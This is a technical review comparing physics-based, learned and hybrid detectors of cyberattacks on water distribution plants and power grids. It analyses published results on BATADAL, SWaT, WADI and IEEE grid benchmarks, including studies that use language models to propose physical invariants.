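The winning entry combined a physical model with machine learning, but it had the advantage of simulating C-Town with the same model that had generated the data. Three entries without a physical model came close behind. The two entries that relied on one module to confirm another's detections finished fifth and sixth, barely ahead of a detector that always raises an alarm, although Taormina and colleagues suggest that such confirmation can reduce errors.

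Chandy's team flagged most of the attack hours but also nearly a third of normal operation, which adds up to more than 22 days of false alarms. Pasha's team raised 14 hours of false alarms but flagged only a third of the attack hours. Chandy's entry scored higher, but many operators would prefer Pasha's. It detected all seven attacks, on average after a smaller share of their duration had passed than with Chandy's, and most of the attack hours it missed came after it had already reported the attack.

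### Why the two cascades don't settle the order

The competition doesn't show that a learned detector in second place lets through too many false alarms, or that a physics-based check in second place is too strict, because the two cascades differed in much more than their order. They used different rules, learned models and thresholds, and Pasha's first stage contained rules as well as learned patterns, so it didn't purely put learning first. Even if everything else had matched, seven attacks on one simulated network would be weak evidence.

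Chandy's false alarms are also hard to attribute to the order of the stages. The rule checks the team described in 2018 flagged only impossible data, so they should rarely have gone off in normal operation. If the 2017 system began with equally strict rules, and its second stage could only confirm or reject their alarms, it should not have produced 541 hours of false alarms. The 2017 rules may have been looser, or the system may have extended its alarms to neighbouring hours. In the 2018 experiments, the team marked the 48 hours before each rule violation as suspicious because this improved the scores.

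The later papers did not test which component should come last. Chandy and colleagues ran the generative model alone on the competition's test data and got an AUC of 0.86. Five of the seven attacks stood out clearly, but the other two appeared only at a more sensitive threshold that also raised false alarms. As future work, they proposed using physical models to correct the learned detector's false alarms, the reverse of their 2017 arrangement. In *Model-based approach for cyber-physical attack detection in water distribution systems* (2018), Housh and Ohar kept their combination of a hydraulic model and anomaly detection and reported the best results then known on the competition data. *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Water Distribution Systems* (Frid, Housh and Kadosh, 2020), from Housh's group, uses a one-class classifier, which learns from examples of a single class.

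A proper test would run the same two detectors on the same data in both orders. It would set the thresholds separately for each order so that both produced the same number of false alarms, then compare how many attacks each order caught. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this.

### Changing who decides

The nearest experiment keeps the order of the stages but changes when the first may settle a case. In *HydroJEV*, Mu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated cyberattacks, physical faults, harmless operational changes and faulty sensors on C-Town. Each method had to name the cause from the same evidence, which included physical consistency checks and residuals from a hydraulic model. The first stage was Jev, a general-purpose commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer in about a second and needs no training on the plant. The second stage was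 six hand-written rules.

In the simplest version, the system accepted Jev's answer whenever it was a harmless change or a faulty sensor, and the rules decided everything else. In one test set of 50 burst pipes, the rules alone identified 39. The cascade identified 26, because Jev had already misclassified 13 bursts that the rules would have caught. This loss is an example of the limit in the formula above, since the rules can't identify bursts that never reach them.

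The researchers then let the first stage dismiss a case only if Jev and the rules gave the same harmless answer. A large language model reviewed the other cases. Across eight test sets, most with 200 cases, this condition reduced the average number of faults dismissed per set from 8.4 to 1.9. On two new test sets, the cascade was about as accurate as sending every case to the language model, and it avoided more than a third of the reviews.

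Requiring two components to agree does not prevent mistakes that both make. In the test set with new kinds of events, 21 of the 76 cases that the system dismissed were attacks. The language model alone would also have missed many of them, but the number of the set's 50 attacks that received a serious diagnosis (attack or physical fault) fell from 20 to 15.

In a comparison by Mu and colleagues, physical checks improved Jev's results when they overrode its answer, but not when they served as input. The three checks compare reported values with one another. When Jev received the results as further evidence, its average F1 over the four causes fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60. When a failed check instead replaced Jev's answer with "attack", the average rose to 0.68.

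That result comes from two simulated test sets, and Jev had no training data from which to learn how much weight to give the new checks. A trained classifier might have used them better. The override also mislabelled every worn pump as an attack, because worn pumps broke the same physical relations as an attack.

Letting a learned model reject alarms also had some success. In a preliminary test on the competition data, Mu and colleagues used Jev to veto alarms from a simple rule. False alarms fell from 11 to 3 in 43 harmless cases, and the system still flagged 52 of 64 attack cases.

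These experiments suggest that the strength of the physical evidence should determine which component decides. A large and lasting violation of a mass balance means that something is wrong with the plant or its data, so it could trigger an alarm without confirmation from the learned detector, as long as the alarm doesn't specify whether the cause is an intruder or a worn pump. The learned detector could then decide when residuals are small, because flaws in the physical model are a more likely explanation for them.

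## Do the two methods miss different attacks?

Adding a second detector catches more attacks only if it detects some that the first misses. The evidence differs between test plants. In BATADAL, intruders concealed most of their attacks, and learned detectors missed contradictions that a physics-based check found. In SWaT, intruders rarely concealed their attacks, and several physics-based checks missed more than half of them.

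### How PIA finds its relations

The closest comparison of the two methods comes from PIA, the detector by Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues that uses physical relations written by a language model. The slightly earlier *InvarLLM* (2024) also uses a language model to extract physical invariants, because experts would otherwise have to find them case by case.

PIA's language model receives a short description of the plant, which covers the meaning of each signal, the connections between pumps, tanks and valves, the size of the tanks and the controllers' switching rules. It also has tools for examining a year of normal data, but no examples of attacks. It proposes relations whose residuals have the form

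$$r_t = g(x_{\le t}) - \theta^{\top}\begin{bmatrix} h(x_{\le t}) \\ 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

where *x*<sub>≤t</sub> stands for all readings up to time *t*. The language model chooses the target *g* and the inputs *h*, and least squares finds the coefficients *θ*. For the invented town tank, *g* could be the hourly rise in level and *h* the inflow and outflow. Even without the tank's floor area of 10 square metres, the fit would return coefficients of about 0.1 and −0.1 metres per cubic metre.

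The tools fit each relation to one part of the normal data and test it on another. They report how often the relation would raise a false alarm, and how often it would react if someone shifted one of its signals by half a standard deviation or reversed the reported state of a pump. The language model uses these results to revise its list, then submits between 4 and 24 relations. Sessions with Claude Opus 5.5 took 52 tool calls on average.

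In operation, a fixed program averages the size of each residual over a short window and divides it by a value that it rarely exceeds in normal operation. A result of 1 therefore marks the edge of normal behaviour for every relation, however large its residuals usually are. The score is the largest of these results,

$$s_t = \max_k u_{k,t},$$

and an alarm goes off when it passes a threshold.

In every session, Opus related each pump's flow to its on/off state and to the pressure rise across it, and required reserve pumps to stay off. It also linked each tank's level to the flows into it, and linked the pressures at stations that share a supply main to each other.

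### Seven attacks, hour by hour

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues compared PIA with PCA, an autoencoder, an LSTM forecaster, an LSTM autoencoder and two other detectors that learn from normal data. All used the same training data, smoothing and rule for setting the threshold.

PIA had a higher F1 on the test attacks (0.878 with Opus, against 0.504 for PCA, the best of the six) because its recall was higher. It flagged 87% of the attack hours and PCA only 35%, with about the same precision (0.885 and 0.904). On an earlier BATADAL recording with seven other attacks, PIA's F1 was also higher, at 0.824 against 0.628.

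The next table shows the share of each test attack during which the alarm was on. The last column shows the highest share among the six learned detectors.

| Attack | Effect hidden from operators? | PIA (Opus 5.5) | PIA (Sonnet 5.5) | PCA | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yes | 85% | 77% | 30% | 30% |
| 9 | Yes | 82% | 19% | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | No | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
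| 12 | Yes | 96% | 51% | 25% | 35% |
| 13 | Yes | 99% | 95% | 17% | 17% |
| 14 | False level sent only to a controller | 19% | 17% | 23% | 23% |

In attacks 10 and 11, the intruder switched on a reserve pump without trying to hide it, so almost any detector would catch them. PIA's advantage comes entirely from the four concealed attacks.

PCA still flagged part of each of the seven attacks, and it was nearly as quick as PIA. Its first alarm came after about 10% of an attack's duration on average, compared with about 7% for PIA. These percentages are calculated from the competition score, which averages speed and accuracy, and the other published figures.

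So the learned detectors didn't miss a different set of attacks. The better ones detected attacks but stopped flagging them before they ended. This is still a serious weakness, because an operator whose alarm stops after a few hours may assume the attack is over. But an F1 score computed by the hour makes PCA appear to have missed most of the attacks entirely.

Any of the six would have been largely redundant alongside PIA with Opus. Adding one could have helped more with the smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose relations covered only 19% of attack 9, compared with 36% for the LSTM autoencoder.

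### Why the learned detectors lost track

Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' explanation is the one that fits the warm-evening attack on the town's tank: an error that is small compared with a signal's daily swings can be large compared with the normal variation in a tight physical relation. Suppose the pressures at two neighbouring pumping stations on the same main rise and fall together, so that the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.2 metres (engineers often express water pressure as the height of a column of water). If an intruder makes one gauge read 2 metres too high, the error is ten standard deviations of that difference.

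PCA can represent this relation too. It would reconstruct both pressures from a common value, leaving an error of 1 metre in each, and the squares of these errors sum to 2. But PCA then adds the squared errors of BATADAL's other 41 signals. If those normally total between 10 and 40, an extra 2 will not stand out. PIA keeps the relations separate and takes the largest result, so one clear violation is enough to raise an alarm.

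Attack 13 worked much like this example. The intruder replayed old readings from one pumping station, and they did not match the live pressure at the station next to it. In attacks 9 and 12, the alarm came from relations between one tank's level and the pressures at the valve and pumping station connected to it.

The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the physical model. A learned detector might narrow the gap without physical equations if it scaled each sensor's error separately and used the largest.

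Two further experiments separated the language model's knowledge of the plant from its access to data. When the model wrote the relations from the description alone, F1 fell by 0.22 with Sonnet and 0.28 with Opus, because textbook relations were too loose for this network. In the opposite experiment, the model had the data tools but only a one-sentence description and signals with meaningless names. F1 was then 0.858 with Opus, hardly lower than before, and 0.842 with Sonnet, up from 0.731 with the full description. The names mattered mainly for locating the attack, where Opus's accuracy fell from 100% to 71%.

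A program can therefore recover much of the physics from recordings, as GeCo did without a language model. The six learned detectors had the same recordings, but they were trained to reproduce all the signals well on average, which does little to make them focus on a relation that hardly varies.

### How much of the gap is tuning

PIA's competition score was 0.927, the same as Giacomoni's team achieved with PCA in 2017, whereas the PCA baseline in the PIA study scored 0.784. The 2017 entry flagged 341 of the 407 attack hours. Only two attacks were unconcealed, and no attack lasted more than 100 hours, so at least 141 of the flagged hours came from concealed attacks. PCA can evidently follow a concealed attack when it is set up well.

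The 2017 teams had an advantage because they could study a recording that contained attacks, some of them labelled. PIA and the competing methods had only normal data, which is closer to what a real waterworks would have. The results suggest that standard learned detectors with standard settings miss concealed attacks on this network, but they don't settle whether all learned detectors must.

Some of the difference also comes from the thresholds. Average precision doesn't depend on the threshold, and by that measure PIA's lead over PCA was smaller, 0.899 against 0.713. PCA's high precision and low recall suggest that a lower threshold would have worked better.

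During PIA's design, the language model also had tools that measured how well each relation responded to artificially shifted readings. Many of the BATADAL intruders hid their attacks by shifting readings, but nobody tuned the six learned detectors on artificial shifts.

Opus's training data might also have included descriptions of the BATADAL attacks, since the competition took place nine years earlier. The result with anonymous signals makes this less likely to explain much, although 43 hourly signals from a well-known data set may be recognisable without their names.

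### Attacks that leave the equations intact

SWaT presents the opposite difficulty. According to *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019), its attackers usually didn't hide the changes they caused. This often makes detection easier for a learned detector, but it leaves less for a mass balance to detect. If an intruder shuts a valve without falsifying the readings, the flow drops, the tank level responds, and the readings still satisfy the mass balance.

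Nijsse and colleagues describe two SWaT attacks that did leave a contradiction in the record. In one, the intruder lowered a tank's level reading by a millimetre a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. In the other, the intruder switched off a pump, but a standby pump kept the water moving, so the record showed normal flow behind a pump that was off.

They mined these two kinds of relations (tank balances, and links between a pump or valve and the flow behind it) from normal data. They used the relations mainly to screen the data that several plants contribute to a shared learned detector. They also tested the relations on each recorded attack, and counted an attack as detected if more than 1% of its readings broke at least one relation.

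| Plant | Relations | Attacks detected | Share of all attack readings that belong to detected attacks | Normal readings that break a relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 5 | 12 of 35 | 10% | 0.21% |
| SWaT | 9 | 20 of 35 | 82% | 0.36% |
| WADI | 7 | 3 of 14 | 20% | 0.14% |

The jump from 10% to 82% comes mostly from one attack, in which an intruder drained water through the filter-cleaning system for ten hours. This attack accounts for about 7,200 of the 10,931 attack readings. None of the first five relations linked the stages the water moved between. With looser requirements for accepting a relation, the mining program found more balances, and 89% of the readings during this attack broke one of them.

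The second SWaT result is probably optimistic. Nijsse and colleagues introduced the looser requirements after the first set missed the ten-hour attack, so they adjusted the method to an attack they already knew about. Their test is also lenient for short attacks. At one reading every five seconds, a five-minute attack has 60 readings, and a single violation is enough to count it as detected. With nine relations, if violations occurred independently, about a fifth of ordinary five-minute stretches would contain at least one, though in practice violations tend to cluster.

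Nijsse and colleagues cite a SWaT audit, Geumhwan Cho's *Attack-level failure analysis of invariant-rule-based anomaly detection in industrial control systems* (2026), which found a similar ceiling of 13 to 16 attacks.

### Missing meters and noise

Nijsse and colleagues blame missing meters for much of this. Suppose nobody measures the outflow from the town tank, and the engineers know only that the town draws between 5 and 15 cubic metres an hour. With 20 cubic metres an hour flowing in, the level may rise by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 metres an hour. If it really rises by 1 metre and an intruder reports 0.6, the false figure passes the check, because the town might be using more water.

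WADI is in this position. It doesn't meter its consumers' demand, and the mining program found no reliable tank balance there, only seven links between pumps or valves and flows. On HAI, the test rig with a boiler and a steam turbine, the program found three weak balances and no links, which was too little to reject any data.

Other attacks get through because the check has to tolerate noise. Nijsse and colleagues set the tolerance for each relation at 1.5 times the 99.9th percentile of the residuals for normal readings. If that came to 2 millimetres over five seconds, a level reading that drifted by 0.1 millimetres a second would always stay within the tolerance, yet it would be 36 centimetres out after an hour. A CUSUM test would accumulate this drift, but this check looks at each five-second step separately.

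That difference helps explain why GeCo, which does accumulate residuals, caught 31 attacks on the same plant. GeCo also has an equation for every sensor and actuator, rather than five or nine relations for the whole plant. To find out what a learned detector would add, a designer should therefore compare it with something as good as GeCo.

### What falls outside the model

A physical model can miss attacks that don't affect the processes it describes. *Learning from Mutants* (2018) set out to replay 36 attacks on SWaT in a simulator built on equations for SWaT's water flows, but only 15 had any effect on those equations. An invariant learned from the simulator's behaviour caught all 15, two of them only after a delay. The paper suggests using the invariant alongside other defences, since it works when an attack leads to unusual physical behaviour.

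In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), visiting teams attacked the real plant while invariants ran inside its controllers. The invariants caught 10 of 18 attacks immediately. The eight misses were of different kinds:

- Six attacks caused no anomaly in the process during the period of observation, so there was nothing for the invariants to contradict. At least one of them might have done so if it had gone on longer.
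- One affected the filter-cleaning stage, which the invariants didn't cover.
- One changed the chemistry of the water, and none of the invariants dealt with chemistry.

A learned detector that covered the whole plant might have caught the last two. It would have had little evidence of the first six unless the commands were unusual. Detecting most of the missed attacks required network data or some other source of evidence, so a hybrid that uses only process data could have raised the number of attacks detected from 10 to perhaps 12.

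### Comparing misses attack by attack

Few publications list which attacks each of two detectors caught, although such lists are the only way to measure overlap. *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems Using Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Networks* (2019) compares its neural network, which trains on normal data, with an earlier detector on SWaT:

| | Earlier detector caught it | Earlier detector missed it |
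|---|---|---|
| **Neural network caught it** | 21 | 8 |
| **Neural network missed it** | 4 | 3 |

The network missed seven of the 36 attacks and the earlier detector missed 11. If their misses were independent, they would share

$$36 \times \frac{7}{36} \times \frac{11}{36} \approx 2.1$$

attacks on average. They shared three, which is too close to 2.1 to count as evidence of dependence. Together they caught 33, the same number as Wolsing and colleagues reached with eight detectors.

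This supports combining detectors in general, but it provides little evidence about the role of physics. The table doesn't show whether the eight attacks that only the network caught had left the plant's physical relations intact. It also omits false alarms and counts any alarm up to 15 minutes after an attack ends as a detection, even though the shortest attack lasted two minutes.

*A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants* (Feng, 2019) addresses the question more directly by comparing three detectors on WADI. The first used rules that a program found by searching 12 days of normal data for patterns without exceptions, such as a flow that always stays above some value while a certain pump runs. The second was an LSTM forecaster. Both had to stay within the same error limit, first 0.01% and then 0.1%, on two further days of normal data. The third used 22 rules that engineers had derived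 from the plant's design.

| Detector | Error limit | Attack types detected, of 15 | Attack readings flagged | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM forecaster | 0.01% | 2 | 12% | 0.03% |
| LSTM forecaster | 0.1% | 8 | 43% | 0.12% |
| Mined rules | 0.01% | 14 | 41% | 0.02% |
| Mined rules | 0.1% | 15 | 47% | 0.21% |
| Design rules | None | 14 | 46% | 0.60% |

At the 0.1% limit, the forecaster and the mined rules flagged almost the same share of attack readings, but the forecaster's alarms were concentrated in fewer attacks. The mined rules detected every type of attack, including seven that the forecaster missed.

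The threshold for detection was low: an attack type counted as detected if the detector flagged a larger share of its readings than of normal ones. Requiring five times the false alarm rate hardly changes the comparison between the forecaster and the mined rules, but it reduces the number of attack types the design rules detect to 11. The reconstruction of this rule miner in the GeCo study also fell far short of the miner's original result.

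It's also debatable how far this is a comparison between physics and learning. At the looser limit, the program produced 45,847 rules for 103 sensors and actuators. Few of those can be laws of nature, and some probably describe how the plant happened to run during those 12 days. Nijsse and colleagues used only relations with a physical meaning and detected three WADI attacks. The more freely a program mines its rules, the more they overlap with what a learned detector would find, and the less a separate learned detector can add.

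### A blind spot in common

Detectors can also miss the same attack because their designers left out the same data. Readings from SWaT's chemical analysers drifted by up to 18 times their usual spread between the normal and attack recordings, as the reagents ran down and the probes became dirty. This drift and a scaling fault kept the F1 score of Nijsse and colleagues' autoencoder at 0.27. Correcting the fault and leaving out the analysers' data raised it to 0.756.

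The drift may also explain why four learned detectors in Shi and colleagues' study flagged most of SWaT's later normal operation. GeCo, which didn't have this problem, predicts each value from the one before it, so a slow drift leaves almost no residual.

Removing the analysers was a reasonable fix, but Nijsse and colleagues also removed them from the search for physical relations. Neither their autoencoder nor their mined relations can now detect an attack that shows only in the water's chemistry, so no rule for combining the two could detect it either.

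## Does the combination beat its better half?

A hybrid detector costs more to build and maintain than either of its parts, so it needs to outperform the better one. It does so in several published experiments, mostly by a small margin and under conditions that favour it.

A fair test compares the physics-based check, the learned detector and the combination on the same attacks and at the same false alarm rate. It also requires fixing every threshold, weight and rule before anyone sees how the detectors respond to those attacks.

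Under the OR rule, each detector needs a higher threshold than it would have alone to keep the overall false alarm rate the same, so it misses some attacks it would otherwise have caught. For example, if an operator tolerates false alarms in 5% of normal periods and the two detectors' false alarms are independent, each detector can have a rate of only about 2.5%, because 1 − 0.975² is about 5%. The combination beats its better detector only if the other detector catches more attacks than the better one loses to its higher threshold.

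Even if a combination outperforms both of its parts, the physics may not be the reason, since two learned detectors that make different mistakes can also do better together. Researchers can check this with an ablation, in which they remove the physical model and measure how much worse the system performs.

Some results can't show whether a hybrid beats its better half. The BATADAL competition scored the winning entry only as a whole. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues compared physical relations with learned detectors but didn't run the two together. In the cascade by Asefi and colleagues, the classifier only labels anomalies that have already been detected, so it can't raise the detection rate.

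### Adding two scores on a power grid

Ruben and colleagues tested the two parts separately and together on 10,000 simulated snapshots of the IEEE 118-bus grid with drifting loads. Their physics-based score is the state-estimation statistic *J*, calculated from the scaled-up residuals.

The learned score uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of readings is, given how the readings normally vary together:

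$$\delta(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu).$$

Here *z* is the new set of readings and *μ* is the average of normal ones. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how closely each pair moves together. Suppose two power flows have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, the squared distance is 4.2. If one is two standard deviations above and the other two below, the squared distance is 80, although each reading is just as far from its own average as before.

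A single detector for the whole grid would have to estimate about 239,000 variances and covariances among 691 measurements from 3,000 training samples. Ruben and colleagues therefore gave each bus its own detector, which usually covers fewer than ten measurements and so needs at most 45 variances and covariances. If any local detector flags a sample, the sample counts as abnormal and its score is the largest distance among the detectors that flagged it. Otherwise, its score is the smallest distance at any bus.

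This rule separates the two groups sharply, because a sample that barely crosses one local threshold jumps from the smallest distances to near the largest. But it makes the AUC depend on the local thresholds, which the researchers chose using labelled errors in the training data.

The system combines the scores by subtracting each one's mean, dividing by its standard deviation and adding the results. Ruben and colleagues say this accounts for each method's confidence, though both methods have the same weight in the sum.

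Over ten random divisions of the data, the average AUC was 0.94 for state estimation, 0.95 for the local detectors and 0.97 for the combination, which sums the two. The combination beat the local detectors, its better half, by 0.02. The paper also reports gains of 3.2% over the whole curve and 6.75% for false alarm rates below 20%, but both are relative to state estimation, the weaker half. Its conclusion presents the 6.75% as if it applied to the whole curve. Few control rooms would tolerate a false alarm rate near 20%, and the paper gives no separate figure for rates of 1% or less.

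The two methods seem to have had trouble with many of the same samples. If both scores were normally distributed with the same spread in normal and abnormal samples, and their errors were independent, their sum would have an AUC of about 0.99. An AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.45 between the scores. This is only a rough estimate, because the real scores aren't normally distributed.

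The more serious problem is the choice of attacks. The paper aims to detect coordinated false data that fit the grid's equations, but the researchers tested the system on random errors inserted in 5% of the samples. State estimation detects such errors comparatively well, but its score would contain only noise in a coordinated attack. If the local detectors kept their AUC of 0.95, adding that noise would lower it to about 0.88 under the same assumptions. The combination could therefore do worse than the learned detector alone against the attacks it was designed to detect.

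### Eight detectors on a real plant

Wolsing and colleagues tested eight detectors on the 36 recorded attacks on SWaT, a real plant, rather than on simulated errors, which are easy to generate in any number. Their main measure was eTaF1. The table gives results for three of the detectors and for several ways of combining all eight, before and after the researchers cleaned up the alarms of four detectors.

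| | Attacks | False alarms | eTaF1 | Attacks, cleaned | False alarms, cleaned | eTaF1, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant (mined rules) | 30 | 217 | 0.386 | 13 | 10 | 0.428 |
| Range check | 23 | 9 | 0.556 | 24 | 1 | 0.520 |
| Steep-change check | 25 | 64 | 0.092 | 26 | 2 | 0.411 |
| Any detector | 33 | 160 | 0.264 | 32 | 40 | 0.266 |
| At least three | 26 | 60 | 0.449 | 25 | 7 | 0.511 |
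| Majority | 17 | 34 | 0.485 | 16 | 6 | 0.489 |
| Optimised weights | 29 | 11 | 0.667 | 28 | 6 | 0.690 |

(Accepting an alarm from any detector gives fewer false alarms than Invariant has alone because the study counts unbroken stretches of alarm. Several short alarms can merge into one, and a stretch that touches an attack isn't false.)

None of the simple voting rules beat the range check's eTaF1, before or after the clean-up; only the weighted vote with optimised weights did. In a weighted vote, each detector that raises an alarm contributes its weight, and the system raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold. A search program chose the weights and threshold that gave the highest eTaF1 on the test attacks, so the result shows what a weighted vote could achieve if the operator knew the attacks in advance.

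The program seems to have fitted the weights closely to this recording. The range check received 0.99, which was also the threshold, so it could raise an alarm alone. Invariant received 0.88. PASAD, a detector that looks for departures from a signal's regular pattern, received −0.91. If only these three detectors raised an alarm, the total would be 0.99 + 0.88 − 0.91 = 0.96, which is below the threshold, so the system would not raise one. That may have helped on this recording, where some of PASAD's alarms did not coincide with any attack, but an engineer would be unlikely to choose this rule for a new plant.

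The clean-up also changed the individual detectors' results. Invariant's detections fell from 30 to 13 when the researchers ignored alarms of ten seconds or less. They suspect many of the original 30 were random alarms that happened to occur during an attack. The remaining 13 are consistent with the SWaT audit cited by Nijsse and colleagues.

The steep-change check, which looks for abrupt rises and falls, improved enough to catch 26 attacks with two false alarms. Requiring three of the eight detectors to agree caught 25 attacks with seven false alarms. On SWaT, much of the apparent benefit of voting therefore came from suppressing alarms that a simple rule about their length or timing could also suppress.

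Voting did better on WADI, where requiring at least two alarms caught 13 of the 14 attacks with four false alarms. The single detector that caught the most attacks found nine, with seven false alarms. This is the study's strongest evidence for combining detectors, since the voting rule needed no tuning. But the same rule gave 68 false alarms on SWaT before the clean-up, and an operator couldn't have known beforehand which plant it would suit. The rule's eTaF1 on WADI was also only 0.392, against 0.581 for the range check, so eTaF1 and the number of attacks caught rank the two differently.

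### A combiner trained at another plant

Wolsing and colleagues also found a way to tune a combination without using attacks on the plant it protects. They trained the eight detectors on normal data from both plants, then trained a combiner on the attacks at one plant and tested it at the other. The combiner learned which patterns of alarms usually accompany an attack.

The best combiner, a small neural network, reached an eTaF1 of 0.709 when transferred from SWaT to WADI. It caught 11 attacks and raised three false alarms, while the range check caught seven attacks and raised four false alarms. From WADI to SWaT, the network reached 0.641 and caught 27 attacks, but it raised 18 false alarms. The cleaned range check caught three fewer attacks and raised only one false alarm.

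The choice of combiner mattered a lot. Of four types that learned from WADI's attacks, two clearly beat the range check on SWaT, one matched its original score and one did worse. The optimised weights from WADI scored only 0.466 on SWaT. The clean-up rules came from studying SWaT alarms, so the test involved some tuning to SWaT. It is still closer to a plant manager's situation than fitting weights to the test attacks would be.

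These results provide little evidence about the value of physical knowledge, because only one of the eight detectors, Invariant, checks relations that the process should obey, and a program mined those relations from data. Wolsing and colleagues show the value of diverse detectors, but they don't report results for the combination without Invariant, so it is unclear how much, if anything, physical knowledge contributed.

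Earlier combinations of supervised classifiers had gained much less. Wolsing and colleagues list five such studies, with improvements of 0.14% to 1.62%. The gains were small partly because the scores were already high. In the study with the smallest gain, the best single classifier had an F1 of 99.58%, so an increase of 0.14 points closed about a third of the gap to 100%. When classifiers are trained and tested on similar attacks, their high scores leave little room to show whether a second method helps.

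### Physical residuals inside a neural network

The clearest evidence that the physics itself helps comes from *Graph Attention Networks with Physical Constraints for Anomaly Detection* (2026), in which Homaei and colleagues feed violations of conservation laws to a neural network. The network represents a water system as a graph, with junctions, tanks and pumps as points and pipes as links. It learns how much weight to give each point's neighbours, and a type of LSTM layer tracks changes over 24 hours.

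At each junction, the system calculates how much water is unaccounted for as a share of the inflow:

$$\phi = \frac{|\,\text{inflow} - \text{outflow} - \text{estimated demand}\,|}{\text{inflow}}.$$

If 20 cubic metres an hour flow in, 12 flow on to other pipes and customers should be using 6, then 2 are unaccounted for and the violation is 2/20, or 0.1. A second feature compares the pressure drop along each pipe with the friction loss expected from its flow and roughness. The neural network takes both features and the ordinary readings as input, and learns from labelled attacks which patterns to flag.

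On the BATADAL test data, the full system had an F1 of 0.979. The researchers then removed or changed one component at a time:

| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.979 |
| Without pressure-drop violations | 0.968 |
| Without mass-balance violations | 0.965 |
| Without either kind of violation | 0.930 |
| With violations not scaled to the flow or pressure | 0.917 |
| Separate hydraulic-model detector | 0.946 |

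Here the combination beats both the learned version without physical features and the physics-based alternative. Removing one kind of violation lowers performance only slightly, while removing both lowers it by almost five points, so each kind seems able to make up for much of the other's absence.

The network did worse when given unscaled violations than when given none, so physical information can evidently do harm if it is badly prepared. An imbalance of 2 cubic metres an hour is serious at a junction that receives 20 but trivial at one that receives 200. Without scaling, the network has to learn for each junction how large an imbalance is serious.

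Homaei and colleagues also tested their system with the physical model's pipe roughness set 15% too high or too low. The full system's F1 stayed above 0.95, while that of the hydraulic-model detector fell to between 0.82 and 0.83. Even with these errors, the full system did better than the network without physical features, which scored 0.930. If this holds elsewhere, it may be a stronger reason to combine the methods than the gain under ideal conditions, since the roughness of old pipes is seldom known exactly.

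They then tested the system on three other simulated networks without retraining it. Its average F1 was 0.925, compared with 0.805 for the hydraulic-model detector. The neural network scored between 0.83 and 0.87 when given only raw readings. The three simulated networks had similar kinds of attack, and the system received their layouts and approximate hydraulic parameters.

The size of these gains may be overstated. The hydraulic-model detector is a reproduction of Housh and Ohar's winning BATADAL entry, and the original's published hourly counts give an F1 of 0.97, which would reduce the advantage from 3.3 points to about one. The winning entry also had a learned part, so it wasn't purely physics-based. It had only a few labelled attacks to learn from, whereas Homaei and colleagues don't say which labelled attacks their network trained on. They also don't report false alarm rates, so readers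 can't compare the detectors at the same rate.

There is another reason to doubt the smaller differences. The training loss includes a penalty for physical violations, and F1 fell by 1.5 points without it. But as printed, the penalty depends only on the recorded data, not on the network's output, so it couldn't have affected what the network learned. Either the printed formula is wrong, or chance differences between training runs can change F1 by a point or more.

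### When the physics goes only into training

An ablation from another field gives a more mixed result for physical penalties. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) trains diffusion models, networks that learn normal data by learning to remove artificial noise from it. The paper compares ordinary training with three schedules for weighting a physical penalty on four data sets, none of them recordings of attacks.

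The schedule that did best overall raised F1 from 0.963 to 0.970 on one data set and from 0.971 to 0.974 on another. On a third, both versions had a perfect F1. On the fourth, Lenze, F1 fell from 0.992 to 0.962, and the other two schedules lowered it further, one of them to 0.910. The researchers acknowledge that they found no benefit on Lenze.

Another schedule gave a larger gain on the predator-prey data, reaching 0.983, but it also caused the drop to 0.910. Without labelled anomalies, a designer would have no obvious way to tell which schedule suits a new machine.

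### The same false alarm target for every detector

Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, come closest to a fair comparison. They set every detector's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate using normal data only, then measured the rate again on separate normal data. They also tested the coordinated attacks that Ruben and colleagues left out.

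The researchers' simulated false data fit the grid's equations exactly. On a 14-bus grid, the chi-squared statistic averaged 43.6 whether or not an attack had shifted one bus's estimated voltage angle by 4 degrees. State estimation with the usual residual tests therefore did not detect the attack, so the researchers looked for signs of it in the estimated states instead.

One detector predicts the next value of an estimated angle from its recent trend and accumulates the forecast errors with CUSUM. Another uses PCA to learn which combinations of voltages and angles occur as loads vary, then measures how far each new estimate departs from them. The combined detector scales both scores and takes the larger. The table shows the share of 50 simulated attacks that each detector caught in the harder tests.

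| Grid and attack | Forecaster | PCA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, slow drift | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 14-bus, slowest drift | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 14-bus, small sudden shift | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| 118-bus, slow drift | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 118-bus, slowest drift | 14% | 48% | 40% |

The forecaster misses a slow drift because its trend estimate adapts to the false values. PCA measures how far the state has moved, however gradually. It can still miss a drift that is too small to detect by the time the test ends, which may explain the lower figure on the larger grid.

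In these tests, combining the forecaster with PCA never did better than PCA alone, and twice it did worse. As with the OR rule, the combined detector needs a stricter threshold. On the 118-bus grid it also raised more false alarms, in 5.6% of normal runs compared with 1.1% for PCA. The difference between 48% and 40% is only four attacks out of 50 and could be chance.

Hoque and colleagues nevertheless argue that the two detectors complement each other, because an attacker who coordinated changes at many buses might keep the state within its usual combinations. They calculate that this would be hard to do by attacking one angle, since on average 88% of such a change falls outside those combinations. Their published detection rates include no attack that the forecaster caught and PCA missed, so the argument remains plausible but untested.

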